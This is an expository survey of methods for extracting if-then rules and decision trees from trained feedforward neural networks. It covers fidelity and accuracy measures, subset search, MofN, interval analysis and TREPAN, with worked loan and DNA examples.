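# Extracting rules and decision trees from trained neural networks

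## Networks, trees, rules and the three measures

Rule extraction restates what a trained neural network computes in a form people can read, usually if-then rules or a decision tree. *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* defines the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that classifies inputs as the network does. The trained network is the source network, and the resulting tree or rule set is the extracted model. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988. They describe a burst of papers in the 1990s, a decline, and a revival when people again became concerned that neural networks were opaque.

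### What a network computes

A feedforward network takes a list of numbers, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and age, and passes it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function *g* to the total:

output = *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

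A common choice for *g* is the sigmoid, which maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. Another is the rectifier, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The units in one layer feed the units in the next, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A decision procedure turns the final numbers into a class, for instance "lend if the output exceeds 0.5". Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs on labelled examples are close to the right answers.

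A single unit is fairly easy to interpret. Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, describe one with five yes/no inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9, which outputs 1 whenever the total exceeds zero. Suppose the inputs record whether a loan applicant has a steady job, their own home, savings, a landline and a missed payment, and that an output of 1 means "lend". An applicant with a job, a home and no missed payment gets 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 without savings and 5 with them, and a landline adds nothing, so the rule "if job and home and no missed payment, lend" always holds. The rule needs the condition on missed payments because an applicant with a job, a home, a missed payment and no savings gets −3. Two more rules complete the description: "if job and home and savings, lend" and "if job and savings and no missed payment, lend".

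Hidden layers make a network's weights hard to interpret, and Craven and Shavlik give three reasons. The first and most obvious is size. The networks of their day had hundreds or thousands of weights, and *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (Dao and Lee, 2020) puts the image classifier ResNet at around 50 million. Second, the effect of one feature can depend on the others and even change direction, so that more debt lowers a poor applicant's score and raises a rich applicant's. No single weight records this. Third, hidden units tend to represent concepts jointly. A concept such as "reliable payer" may correspond to a pattern across thirty units, each of which also takes part in other patterns, so nobody could offer a refused applicant a large weight between two such units as a reason.

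### Trees, rules and tables

The extracted model has to take some readable form, and a few forms recur throughout the literature.

| Form | What it is | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Tests arranged in branches, with a class at the end of each branch | Income above 30,000? If not, refuse. If so, refuse anyone with a missed payment and lend to the rest. |
| Rule set | A collection of if-then statements | If income is above 30,000 and there is no missed payment, lend; otherwise refuse. |
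| Decision table | A grid that lists every combination of conditions with its outcome | Income above 30,000 or not, missed payment or not: four rows, one of which ends in "lend". |
| m-of-n rule | A condition that holds when at least m of n listed tests are true | Lend if at least two of these hold: steady job, own home, savings. |
| Axis-aligned split | A tree test on a single feature | Income above 30,000. |
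| Oblique split | A tree test on a weighted sum of several features | Income minus twice the debts above 10,000. |

Every path from the top of a decision tree to a leaf is an if-then rule whose conditions are the tests along the way (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019, *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*). The m-of-n form combines the three rules for the unit above into one, which requires a steady job and at least two of home, savings and no missed payment. A 3-of-6 condition replaces twenty ordinary conjunctions.

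Suppose a network approves everyone whose income exceeds twice their debts. One oblique split represents this rule exactly. A tree with axis-aligned splits can only approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase, and each step requires more tests. Axis-aligned splits are easier to read, though. A loan officer can check "income above 30,000" at a glance, while a weighted sum of eight features is not much easier to read than the network unit it came from.

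Standard tree learners such as CART and C4.5 build a tree from the top down. At each node they try the available splits, score each by how well it separates the classes, keep the best one and repeat the procedure on each resulting group. CART's usual score is Gini impurity, the chance of mislabelling a random member of a group by drawing its label at random from the same group. Suppose that of 100 past applicants, 60 repaid and 40 defaulted. Their impurity is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. If a split at an income of 30,000 puts 45 repayers and 5 defaulters above it (impurity 0.18) and 15 repayers and 35 defaulters below it (impurity 0.42), the weighted average is 0.30, a drop of 0.18. If a split on age produces one group with 32 repayers and 18 defaulters and another with 28 and 22, the average is about 0.477, hardly any drop, so the learner chooses income. C4.5 works the same way but uses a score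 based on entropy.

The procedure is greedy, since it never reconsiders an earlier split, and it runs out of data quickly. After five levels of splits, 100 applicants leave only about three per node.

Changing the labels turns such a learner into an extraction method. Schaaf and colleagues describe the simplest version, which trains the network, runs it on the training inputs, and fits a tree to the network's outputs instead of the true answers. TREPAN, an algorithm from the 1990s, also uses queries, which are artificial inputs created only to see what the network outputs for them.

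### Fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted model gives the same output as the source network. Accuracy is the share on which a model gives the correct label. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes the two as

fidelity = 1 − Prob{*f*_R(*x*) ≠ *f*_N(*x*)}
accuracy = 1 − Prob{*f*_R(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*)}

where *f*_R is the function the rules compute, *f*_N the network's function, *h* the true one, and *x* ranges over a test set.

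The two can differ. In an invented example using the same 100 applicants, a network gets 85 right. Of its 15 mistakes, ten are refusals of self-employed people who did repay, and five are approvals of people who defaulted. A tree extracted from the network contains the branch "self-employed: refuse" and matches the network on 95 applicants.

| | Tree agrees with network | Tree disagrees |
|---|---|---|
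| Network right (85) | 81 | 4 |
| Network wrong (15) | 14 | 1 |

The tree's fidelity is 95%. Its accuracy is 82%, because it is right on the 81 inputs that the network also gets right and on 1 that the network gets wrong. It reproduces 14 of the network's 15 mistakes, including all ten refusals of the self-employed, and adds four of its own. The accuracy of a tree can differ from that of the network by no more than the share of inputs on which they disagree, so a tree with 95% fidelity to this network, which is 85% accurate, must have an accuracy between 80% and 90%. At 100% fidelity the two accuracies are equal. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that decomposes a network completely into a list of rules, and the full list has exactly the network's accuracy on test data.

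A fidelity figure needs a baseline. The network above approves 55 applicants and refuses 45, so a "tree" with no tests that always outputs "lend" would score 55%, and 95% is a real achievement. If a stricter lender's network refuses 91 applicants in 100, a tree that always outputs "no" has a fidelity of 91%, though it contains no information about why anyone gets a loan. For this lender, a tree with 94% fidelity closes only 3 of the 9 points between the baseline and 100%, or a third of the gap. For the first lender, the same 94% would close 87% of the gap.

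Real data sets can be imbalanced in this way. In *Adult*, a standard collection of census records for predicting whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars, 78% of the test cases belong to the larger class, and *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports a neural network that predicted that class 80% of the time. A tree that always predicts the larger class would therefore have 80% fidelity to that network, and any explanation with lower fidelity does worse than this trivial tree. One remedy is to compute fidelity separately for each class, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists as a practice for imbalanced data. The always-"no" tree then scores 100% on the refusals and 0% on the approvals. *DeforestVis* (2023) warns that overall agreement can also mislead when some errors matter more than others. A bank loses more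 by making a bad loan than by turning away a good customer, but fidelity counts both disagreements equally.

Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. The usual choice is a held-out test set that resembles the training data. But a network produces an output for any combination of numbers, even an impossible one such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and a tree that agrees with it on 95% of real applicants may agree on far fewer artificial ones. That difference doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how the network treats present customers, but it does to someone who wants to know what the network will do after a recession has shifted everyone's income.

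Comparisons between methods have the same problem. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) abandons a common fidelity measure for the methods it tests, because each method generates its own samples in its own region of the input space.

Comprehensibility is how well people can read and use the extracted model. Researchers mostly approximate it with counts. The standard ones, given by Zhou, are the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule. Schaaf and colleagues use average path length, the average number of tests an input passes through before it reaches a leaf. These proxies can disagree. A tree that classifies 90% of applicants with one test and sends the rest through a subtree of 500 nodes has a short average path but is still unreadable. User studies, in which people try to work with the extracted rules, are needed to test whether small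 size makes a model understandable at all. Shortening a model can also reduce its fidelity. NN2Rules also reports a subset of its full rule list, which was easier to read but no longer matched the network everywhere.

### The taxonomy of 1995

The field's vocabulary comes largely from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995). They argued that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some ability to explain their outputs. They compared extraction methods on five criteria: the form of the rules, how much of the network's internal structure the method uses (which they called translucency), the quality of the rules, the amount of computation extraction requires, and portability, meaning how well the method carries over to other architectures and training regimes. Quality included fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility,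 plus a fourth measure, consistency. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training runs classify the test examples alike.

Translucency is the criterion that later surveys kept. A decompositional method uses the weights or hidden activations. It typically derives a rule for each unit, as with the five-input unit above, and then substitutes the rules into one another until only input features remain. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that this assumes every hidden unit is either on or off after training. A sigmoid unit that outputs 0.5 is neither, so a rule can't treat it as true or false.

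A pedagogical method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, but it misses any behavior that the inputs it tries don't trigger. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. For example, one might find from the weights that the landline feature has no influence, drop it, and then learn a tree from the network's outputs.

The borders between these categories are not firm. Zhou classifies an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik published in 1994 as eclectic, while Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, credit Craven and Shavlik's work of that year with introducing the pedagogical approach. Craven and Shavlik called methods that describe single units "local" and methods that describe the whole network "global". Most writers now use "local" for the explanation of a single decision.

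Zhou reports that extracting rules from a network is NP-hard in many cases, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Learning rules directly from the data is often NP-hard as well, so training a network first does not remove the difficulty.

### Two aims

Zhou's paper starts from an extraction algorithm he had built with two colleagues. It gave high fidelity with moderate accuracy in one configuration and the reverse in another, and they had not said which a user should prefer. When the network errs on an applicant, the rules lose accuracy if they match the network and fidelity if they match the truth. Zhou argued that researchers had failed to separate two aims, explaining the network and using it to get a better small model. He would drop accuracy as a criterion for explanation and fidelity as a criterion for a better small model.

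One reason to pursue the second aim through a network, rather than training a small tree directly on the data, is that the network can label any combination of features, as *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) notes. The tree learner then doesn't run out of examples a few levels down. Comparing the extracted tree with one trained on the original labels tests whether using the network helps. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, made that comparison for TREPAN and found that its trees were more accurate, at similar complexity, in the domains where networks beat ordinary tree learners.

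High fidelity does not guarantee such a gain. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple surrogates to networks that predict a number. In several cases, surrogates with high fidelity did worse than linear models trained directly on the data. They had captured most of the network's behaviour but missed the part that made it more accurate than a linear model.

Fidelity is necessary for the first aim, and Ras and colleagues call it arguably the most important property of an explanation. But it measures only agreement between outputs. If postcode and income are closely correlated in the test data, a tree that splits on postcode can almost perfectly match a network that relies on income, and an auditor who trusted the tree would wrongly accuse the bank of relying on postcode.

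Zhou's distinction also determines whether to keep the branch "self-employed: refuse". An auditor needs the branch because it reveals ten wrong refusals in a hundred applications. A bank that wants a small, accurate model to replace the network should remove the branch, although this will lower the model's fidelity.

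## Reading rules from a network's weights, 1988 to 1995

The first attempts to read rules out of a neural network came from people who built expert systems, which give advice or diagnoses using stored if-then rules. Writing these rules was slow and costly because engineers had to get them from a human expert and then debug them. In *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, Gallant (1987) replaced the stored rules with a neural network trained on examples. His system, MACIE, still justified its conclusions with if-then rules, although the network contained none.

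Gallant's test case was an imaginary lemonade factory with eight possible faults and eight gauges, each misreading between 5% and 25% of the time. A network with no hidden layer learned to diagnose the faults in about a minute. It scored around 810 points out of 1,000 on randomly drawn noisy cases, against 513 for always giving the most common answer. It diagnosed a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges read normal, if the other readings were consistent with one. An engineer writing rules by hand would probably begin with "if a hydrogen gauge shows a problem" and miss those cases.

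MACIE also handled missing readings by calculating how much they could affect the diagnosis. In a small example of Gallant's, three inputs each take the value +1 for true or −1 for false, and the diagnosis with the highest total is chosen.

| Diagnosis | Constant | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 |

Suppose the user knows only that V2 is true. The totals so far are 1 for G1, −3 for G2 and 4 for G3. G3 leads G2 by 7, and the two unknown inputs can change that gap by at most |2 − 3| + |−5 − (−4)| = 2, so MACIE eliminates G2. It then prompts the user for V3, because G1 wins if V3 is true and G3 wins if it is false. If V3 is true, the resulting rule is "if V2 and V3, then G1". The rule omits V1 because its value could not change the winner.

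A rule of this kind is valid when the inputs it omits cannot change the answer, whatever values they take. The methods of the next eight years differ mainly in how they look for such rules and how strictly they check them.

### Subset search

Saito and Nakano (1988) built a medical expert system around a multilayer network trained on only 300 patients. It diagnosed almost as well as a rule-based system. They compared the knowledge they extracted from the network with what doctors knew, and proposed using the rules to confirm diagnoses. Craven describes their extraction method as a search through combinations of symptoms, shortest first. To check a candidate rule, they switched on the symptoms it required and left every other input at zero. In a second test, they also switched on the symptoms the rule excluded. They accepted a candidate if the network gave the rule's diagnosis in the first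 test but not in the second.

This check lets false rules through. Suppose a network diagnoses a disease only in patients who have a fever and no rash, cough or jaundice. The candidate rule "fever, no rash, no cough" passes because the network gives the diagnosis for fever alone and withdraws it once rash and cough appear. But the rule also covers feverish patients with jaundice, whom the network would not diagnose. The check does not detect this error because it never switches jaundice on.

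The number of candidate rules is also a problem. A rule can require, exclude or ignore each yes/no input, so *n* inputs allow 3ⁿ conjunctions, about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. Saito and Nakano limited the number of conditions per rule and considered only combinations that occurred in the training data. With 20 inputs, a limit of four conditions leaves about 87,000 conjunctions. Even so, Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, report that the method produced more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

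*Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) describes KT, an algorithm that reduces the search by extracting rules from one unit at a time. Fu tested it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. KT extracts confirming rules, which give conditions for a conclusion, and disconfirming rules, which give conditions against it. Within a unit, the sign of a weight determines the direction of its effect. An input with a positive weight can only push the unit towards "on", so a rule for "on" never needs to require that input to be off. Using the signs this way cuts the number of possible combinations for a unit with n inputs from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ, which is about a million for 20 inputs.

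Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version of this search, SUBSET, to compare with their new method. For each unit, it looks for sets of positive weights that add up to more than the threshold, which is the bias with its sign reversed. For each such set, it looks for the smallest groups of negative weights that could cancel the surplus. The resulting rule requires every input in the positive set to be true and at least one input in each cancelling group to be false. The loan unit's condition "no missed payment" comes from this second step, because the weights for a job and a home together exceed the threshold by only 1, and the missed payment's weight of −4 cancels that.

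Another unit has five yes/no inputs, A to E, each with a weight of 4, and a bias of −10. One true input gives a total of 4 − 10 = −6, two give −2 and three give 2, so any three switch the unit on. The search finds no rules among the single inputs or pairs, and ten among the triples: ABC, ABD, ABE, ACD, ACE, ADE, BCD, BCE, BDE and CDE. Larger sets also switch the unit on, but the algorithm deletes them because each contains a triple that is already a rule. The ten rules are correct and complete, but a reader would need a while to notice that they amount to 3-of-5.

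The list soon becomes too long to read as the number of inputs grows. The table gives the number of conjunctive rules for a unit that needs any three of its inputs and for a unit that needs more than half of them.

| Inputs | Subsets of inputs | Rules if any three suffice | Rules if more than half are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 165 | 462 |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | 1,330 | 352,716 |
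| 31 | 2,147,483,648 | 4,495 | 300,540,195 |

In m-of-n form each of these units needs one rule.

Ordering the inputs by weight saves some work, since if the input with the largest weight can't switch a unit on alone, no other single input can. Craven cites a result by Sethi and Yoo that the search still grows exponentially with this shortcut, so researchers limited it. Fu and Gallant capped the number of conditions per rule, while SUBSET caps the number of sets it collects for each unit. With caps of *p* positive sets and *q* cancelling groups for each set, a unit yields up to *p*(1 + *q*) rules. Raising the caps improves fidelity and produces more rules.

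Subset search also treats every unit as fully on or fully off. In the example, totals of 2 and −2 give sigmoid outputs of 0.88 and 0.12, which subset search rounds to 1 and 0. This rounding is harmless in one unit, but the errors can add up across several. If ten units at 0.12 feed the next layer through equal weights, they contribute as much as 1.2 fully active units, yet the rules count all ten as off. Fu reduced the problem by using steeper sigmoids. Multiplying the total by 5 before applying the sigmoid brings the two outputs to within 0.0001 of 1 and 0.

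### Knowledge-based networks and MofN

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the rule lists SUBSET produced often hid m-of-n conditions, and they designed an algorithm, MofN, to look for these directly. It works on networks built by a program called KBANN, which turns each conclusion in an expert's rule set into a unit and each condition into a heavily weighted link. KBANN also adds light links to other inputs, so that training can pick up conditions the expert left out. For instance, a unit with three inputs of weight 4 and a bias of −10 is on only when all three are true, so it represents an ordinary three-condition rule. If training raises two light links to about 4, it becomes the 3-of-5 unit above.

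After ordinary training on labelled examples, MofN extracts the revised rules in six steps.

1. Cluster the links into each unit by weight. The algorithm starts with every link in its own cluster and keeps merging the closest two until no pair is closer than 0.25.
2. Give every link in a cluster the cluster's average weight.
3. Drop the clusters that do not matter. Some can never affect whether the unit's total passes its threshold. To find others, the algorithm runs the training examples through the network with each cluster silenced in turn, and drops a cluster if the unit's state never changes.
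4. Freeze the weights and retrain only the biases, with a steeper sigmoid, because the earlier steps may have shifted the point at which a unit switches on.
5. Write each unit as a rule with a threshold and a few weighted groups of conditions.
6. Where five or fewer plain m-of-n rules can replace a weighted rule, make the replacement.

Towell and Shavlik show the early steps of their algorithm on a unit with seven links, which form a cluster of three with an average weight of 6.1 and a cluster of four with an average weight of 1.1. One heavy link and all four light ones add up to 10.5, while two heavy links alone add up to 12.2. If the threshold is between those figures, the light links never affect whether the total exceeds it, so the algorithm drops them and the unit becomes a 2-of-3 rule.

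Their example for the last step is a unit that is on when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. Three rules replace this sum. The unit is on if at least two of B, C, D and E are true, if at least one of them and at least two of X, Y and Z are true, or if X, Y and Z are all true. The whole procedure takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of links per unit, whereas the time for subset search grows exponentially.

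The main tests came from molecular biology. In the first, the network had to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. Towell and Shavlik had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long, and a set of rules from the biological literature that classified none of the 106 as promoters. In the second, the network had to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when it makes a protein. Here they used 1,000 sequences and 21 textbook rules, which classified 61% correctly.

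Towell and Shavlik ran tenfold cross-validation ten times, training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest in rotation. On promoters, the MofN rules were significantly more accurate than those of SUBSET, the tree learner C4.5 and two programs that used the biologists' rules without a network. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the network's. On splice junctions, C4.5 did as well as MofN, so training a network first did not improve accuracy there. SUBSET was much worse than all the others.

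Fidelity, which Towell and Shavlik measured on the training examples, also favoured MofN.

| Task | Method | Overall agreement with the network | Where the network is right | Where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |

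(The overall 99% is higher than both of its parts, which must be due to rounding or averaging over runs.) The last column matters most to an auditor. When the network erred on a promoter example, the MofN rules made the same error only one time in ten. A trained network makes few mistakes on its own training data, so these percentages probably rest on a handful of cases. But in both tasks the rules mostly corrected the network's mistakes, so an auditor reading the rules would miss most of them.

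On splice junctions, the extracted rules were more accurate on test examples than the network. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to extraction acting as severe pruning, which removes the links with small weights that the network had used to fit chance patterns in the training data. They had earlier found the same advantage on promoters, but it disappeared when they trained the network in a way that reduced overfitting. In Zhou's terms, MofN served the aim of getting a better small model, though it explained the network somewhat less well.

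SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN produced fewer rules than the biologists had started with and about as many conditions, although this count leaves out any extra rules from the last step. One promoter network with 3,000 links yielded nine rules, which are not easy to understand. For example, one holds when 3.8 times the matches to one DNA pattern, plus 3.0 times the matches to another, minus 3.0 times the matches to a third, exceeds 10. Towell and Shavlik called the rules "somewhat murky", but pointed out that biologists already use weight tables of a similar form.

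The researchers learned something about biology from the extracted rules. The original rules required two binding sites and a certain twist in the DNA, but both MofN and SUBSET dropped the twist. A program that edits rules directly, without a network, also dropped it, so the result was not an artifact of extraction.

Towell and Shavlik also ran tests on artificial problems whose correct rules they knew. One problem is to decide whether exactly two of six conditions hold, which takes either 15 conjunctive rules of six conditions each or a single rule that combines two m-of-n tests. They gave KBANN deliberately damaged versions of the correct rules and measured how many examples it needed to recover. In all but one of the cases they plotted, the MofN rules needed less training data than the network to classify every example correctly. The plots leave out seven of the 15 damaged versions of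 the exactly-two problem, on which the network never learned its training data. Extraction rarely recovered the right rules from those networks.

MofN needs a network whose weights already fall into clusters and whose hidden units already have names. Training can change what a hidden unit responds to, which makes its name misleading in the extracted rule. Craven and Shavlik later extended the method to ordinary networks by using a training objective that pushes weights into clusters. Alexander and Mozer also avoided the subset search by comparing a unit's weights with templates that each represent an m-of-n rule. The number of templates grows with the square of the number of links, so a unit with 20 links requires a few hundred comparisons, while a subset search has a million possible combinations.

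### Proving a rule with intervals

None of these methods guarantees that a rule holds in the whole network. Gallant returned to the question in 1993 with a check that accepts only valid rules. As Craven explains it, the check fixes the inputs that the rule mentions and lets every other input take any value in its range. For "if A, B and C, then on" in the 3-of-5 unit, A, B and C are 1 while D and E can each be anything from 0 to 1. The total then lies between 2 and 10 and the output between 0.88 and 1, so the rule is valid. For "if A and B, then on", the total lies between −2 and 10, so the check rejects the rule. In a network with hidden layers, the range of each unit's output becomes an input range for the next layer.

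Thrun (1995) generalised this check into validity interval analysis, which also passes ranges backward from the outputs. The method tests a rule by fixing its conditions at the inputs, requiring the opposite of its conclusion at the output and looking for a contradiction. For "if A, B and C, then on", the test requires the unit to be off, which means a total below zero. A, B and C already bring the total to 2, so D and E would have to contribute less than −2. They can't with positive weights, so no input breaks the rule. For "if A and B, then on", the same requirement means that C + D + E must be less than 0.5. This narrows the ranges of C, D and E from 0–1 to 0–0.5 but does not make them empty, so the proof fails. For yes/no inputs, the only case left is C, D and E all off, which is a counterexample.

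The backward step works because the sigmoid always rises with its total, so any limit on a unit's output translates into a limit on a weighted sum, and the limits connecting one layer to the next are linear inequalities. Thrun computed the ranges with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under such inequalities. Linear programming can also handle conditions on several inputs at once. If A + B + C + D + E is at least 3, the smallest possible total is 4 × 3 − 10 = 2, which proves the 3-of-5 rule in one test instead of ten. A network with many classes usually chooses the class with the largest output, and Thrun could also test when one output exceeds all the others.

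For real-valued inputs, the search starts with a rule that covers a single training example and widens it. If the network approves an applicant with an income of 32,000 and debts of 5,000, the first rule covers only those values. The method might then widen the income condition to anything between 30,000 and 32,000 and test the new rule. If the proof succeeds, the method keeps the wider rule and tries to widen it again. Thrun demonstrated validity interval analysis on a robot arm. Craven notes that Thrun gave no search procedure for problems that mix yes/no features with numbers, as most loan applications do.

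Interval analysis doesn't need near-binary units or special training, but it can miss true rules because it treats the hidden units in a layer as if they varied independently. Suppose two hidden units are on for applicants who own a home, two others are on for those who don't, and the output is on, meaning approval, if at least two of the four are on. Exactly two are always on, so the network approves everyone. To prove this, the analysis assumes that the output is off, so fewer than two hidden units are on, and looks for a contradiction. No applicant could produce that combination, but each unit taken separately could still be on or off, so every range stays at 0–1 and the analysis finds no contradiction. It can only prove narrower rules, one for owners and one for non-owners.

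### Pruning first, then rounding

According to Craven, Setiono and Liu (1995) simplified the network before extracting rules from it. During training they added a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, and they repeatedly removed links. They then ran the training data through the network, clustered each hidden unit's output values, and replaced the values in each cluster with one number. After retraining the network to make up for the rounding, they wrote rules for the hidden and output units, using the training examples as starting points for the search.

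Clustering a hidden unit's outputs allows for values such as 0.5, which don't fit an on-off reading. If a unit's outputs for 100 applicants gather around 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, it gets three states. Three such units have 27 combinations of states, few enough to check one by one. If pruning has left each unit with four yes/no inputs, only 16 input patterns per unit need sorting into states. Thirty such units would have more than 200 trillion combinations of states. Setiono and Liu obtained concise rule sets from networks with few hidden units, and researchers later applied the approach to credit decisions. Because the search starts from training examples, it can miss rules that no example illustrates.

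### Networks trained without rules in mind

Craven's main objection to these methods is that they lack generality. Hidden units in ordinary networks often take intermediate values. Concepts also tend to spread over many units, so a rule for one unit may not describe anything a person would recognise. Large networks are sometimes the most accurate, but a rule for every unit in one makes a very long list. Twenty-five years later, Dao and Lee still gave the difficulty of keeping track of complex rules as the weakness of rule extraction.

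Special training avoids this problem by producing a different network. Craven points out that a network with pruned or clustered weights tends to learn different patterns from an ordinary one, and that the ordinary one will be more accurate on some problems. A bank whose ordinary network was more accurate could train a second, readable network and extract rules from it, but those rules would not explain the network that makes the better decisions. According to Craven, these methods also could not extract rules from an arbitrary classifier, such as an ensemble that combines the answers of several models.

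## Growing a tree by querying the network, 1994 to 1999

A network returns an output for any input, regardless of its weights or how it was trained. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, used this property to treat extraction as a learning problem. Their program learned rules from examples that the network had labelled, instead of searching for them among combinations of conditions. The network served as an oracle, the learning-theory term for a source that returns the right label for any input a learner submits. Its labels are right by definition because the aim is to copy the network, including its mistakes.

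The 1994 program queried the oracle about whether every input in a region belonged to one class. This is the same as testing a rule, and for a network with hidden layers it requires something like Thrun's interval analysis, which can miss true rules. The next program, TREPAN, therefore queries the label of one input at a time. It also produces a tree because, Craven explains, a method that collects rules one by one has increasing trouble finding inputs that no rule covers yet, while a tree assigns a class to every input from the start.

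### How TREPAN builds a tree

TREPAN first relabels the training examples with the network's outputs, so a self-employed applicant who repaid is now labeled "refuse" if that is the network's output. The tree begins as a single leaf, and TREPAN splits one leaf at a time.

C4.5 and CART finish one branch before they start the next. The order hardly matters for them, since they decide whether to split a node by looking at that node alone. TREPAN has to stop while the tree is still small enough to read, so it begins with the leaf that costs the most fidelity. The score of a leaf *N* is

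*f*(*N*) = reach(*N*) × (1 − fidelity(*N*))

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is measured on those inputs alone. Suppose 40% of applicants reach one leaf and its label matches for 90% of them. Its score is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Another leaf receives 10% of applicants and matches the network on half, so it scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and TREPAN splits this one, although it receives a quarter as many people. Each score is the share of all applicants on whom the tree disagrees with the network at that leaf. If the other leaves are perfect, the tree's fidelity is 91%, and further splits below the second leaf can raise it to 96% at most.

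TREPAN chooses the test for a leaf using a set minimum number of examples. If the minimum is 1,000 and only 60 training examples reach the leaf, it generates 940 more and labels them with the network. The generated examples must satisfy every test on the path from the top of the tree to the leaf. For a path that requires an income above 30,000 and at least one of home and savings, TREPAN draws an income from the part of the training distribution above 30,000, makes either home or savings true, and draws every other feature according to how often its values occur in the training data. No feature may appear in two m-of-n tests on the same path, because finding values that satisfy several overlapping tests can be a hard search problem.

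TREPAN starts with the best single-feature test, scored by entropy as in C4.5, and tries to extend it by adding a condition. It can leave *m* unchanged, which turns "steady job" into "steady job or own home", or raise *m* by one, which turns it into "steady job and own home". Repeating these steps can produce 2-of-3 or 5-of-10 tests. In the version in Craven's thesis, the program keeps the two best candidates at each stage and accepts an extension only if it changes the division of the examples by a statistically significant amount. This check is needed because, with thousands of examples and many possible conditions, some extension nearly always brings a tiny gain by chance.

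Growth stops for two reasons. A node remains a leaf if TREPAN is confident that almost all inputs reaching it belong to one class. More exactly, the chance that the share of the most common class is below 1 − ε must be less than δ. If every example so far has the same class, Craven's formula for the number needed is

*z*²(1 − ε)/ε

where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, *z* is 1.645 and the leaf needs 52 examples of one class and no exceptions. The second limit applies to the whole tree and is simply a maximum number of internal nodes, set by the user.

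### The first experiment

*Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* reports tests on four tasks with two classes each. The first was to predict the party of a member of Congress from 15 votes (435 examples), with a vote on physicians' fees removed to make the problem harder. The second was to diagnose heart disease from 13 features (303 patients). The other two, from molecular biology, were to recognise promoters in sequences of 57 DNA letters (468 examples) and to decide from 64 features whether a stretch of DNA codes for protein (20,000 examples).

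The networks had either no hidden layer or one of 5, 10, 20 or 40 units, with the size chosen by cross-validation on the training set. TREPAN used at least 1,000 examples to choose each split and built at most 15 internal nodes, the number in a full binary tree four tests deep. C4.5 and ID2-of-3, a tree learner by Murphy and Pazzani that also uses m-of-n tests, learned from the original labels. The figures are test-set averages from tenfold cross-validation (fourfold for protein coding).

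| Task | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% |
| Voting | 95.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those of both tree learners on all four tasks. The difference was statistically significant on every task except promoters. The networks were still 1.4 to 3.0 points more accurate than TREPAN's trees.

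Because each task has two classes, the figures also determine how many of the network's mistakes each tree repeats. On promoters, the tree disagrees with the network on 14.3% of sequences and is 3.0 points less accurate. It must therefore be wrong where the network is right on about 8.7% of sequences, and right where the network is wrong on about 5.7%. The network errs on 9.4% of sequences, so the tree corrects about 60% of its errors and repeats 40%. The same arithmetic gives 58% repeated for protein coding, 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease. An auditor looking for the network's mistakes could learn much more from the heart disease tree than from the promoter tree, although both were useful classifiers.

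TREPAN does better on node counts, but an m-of-n test with ten conditions counts as only one node. The paper therefore also counts symbols, one for each condition in each test.

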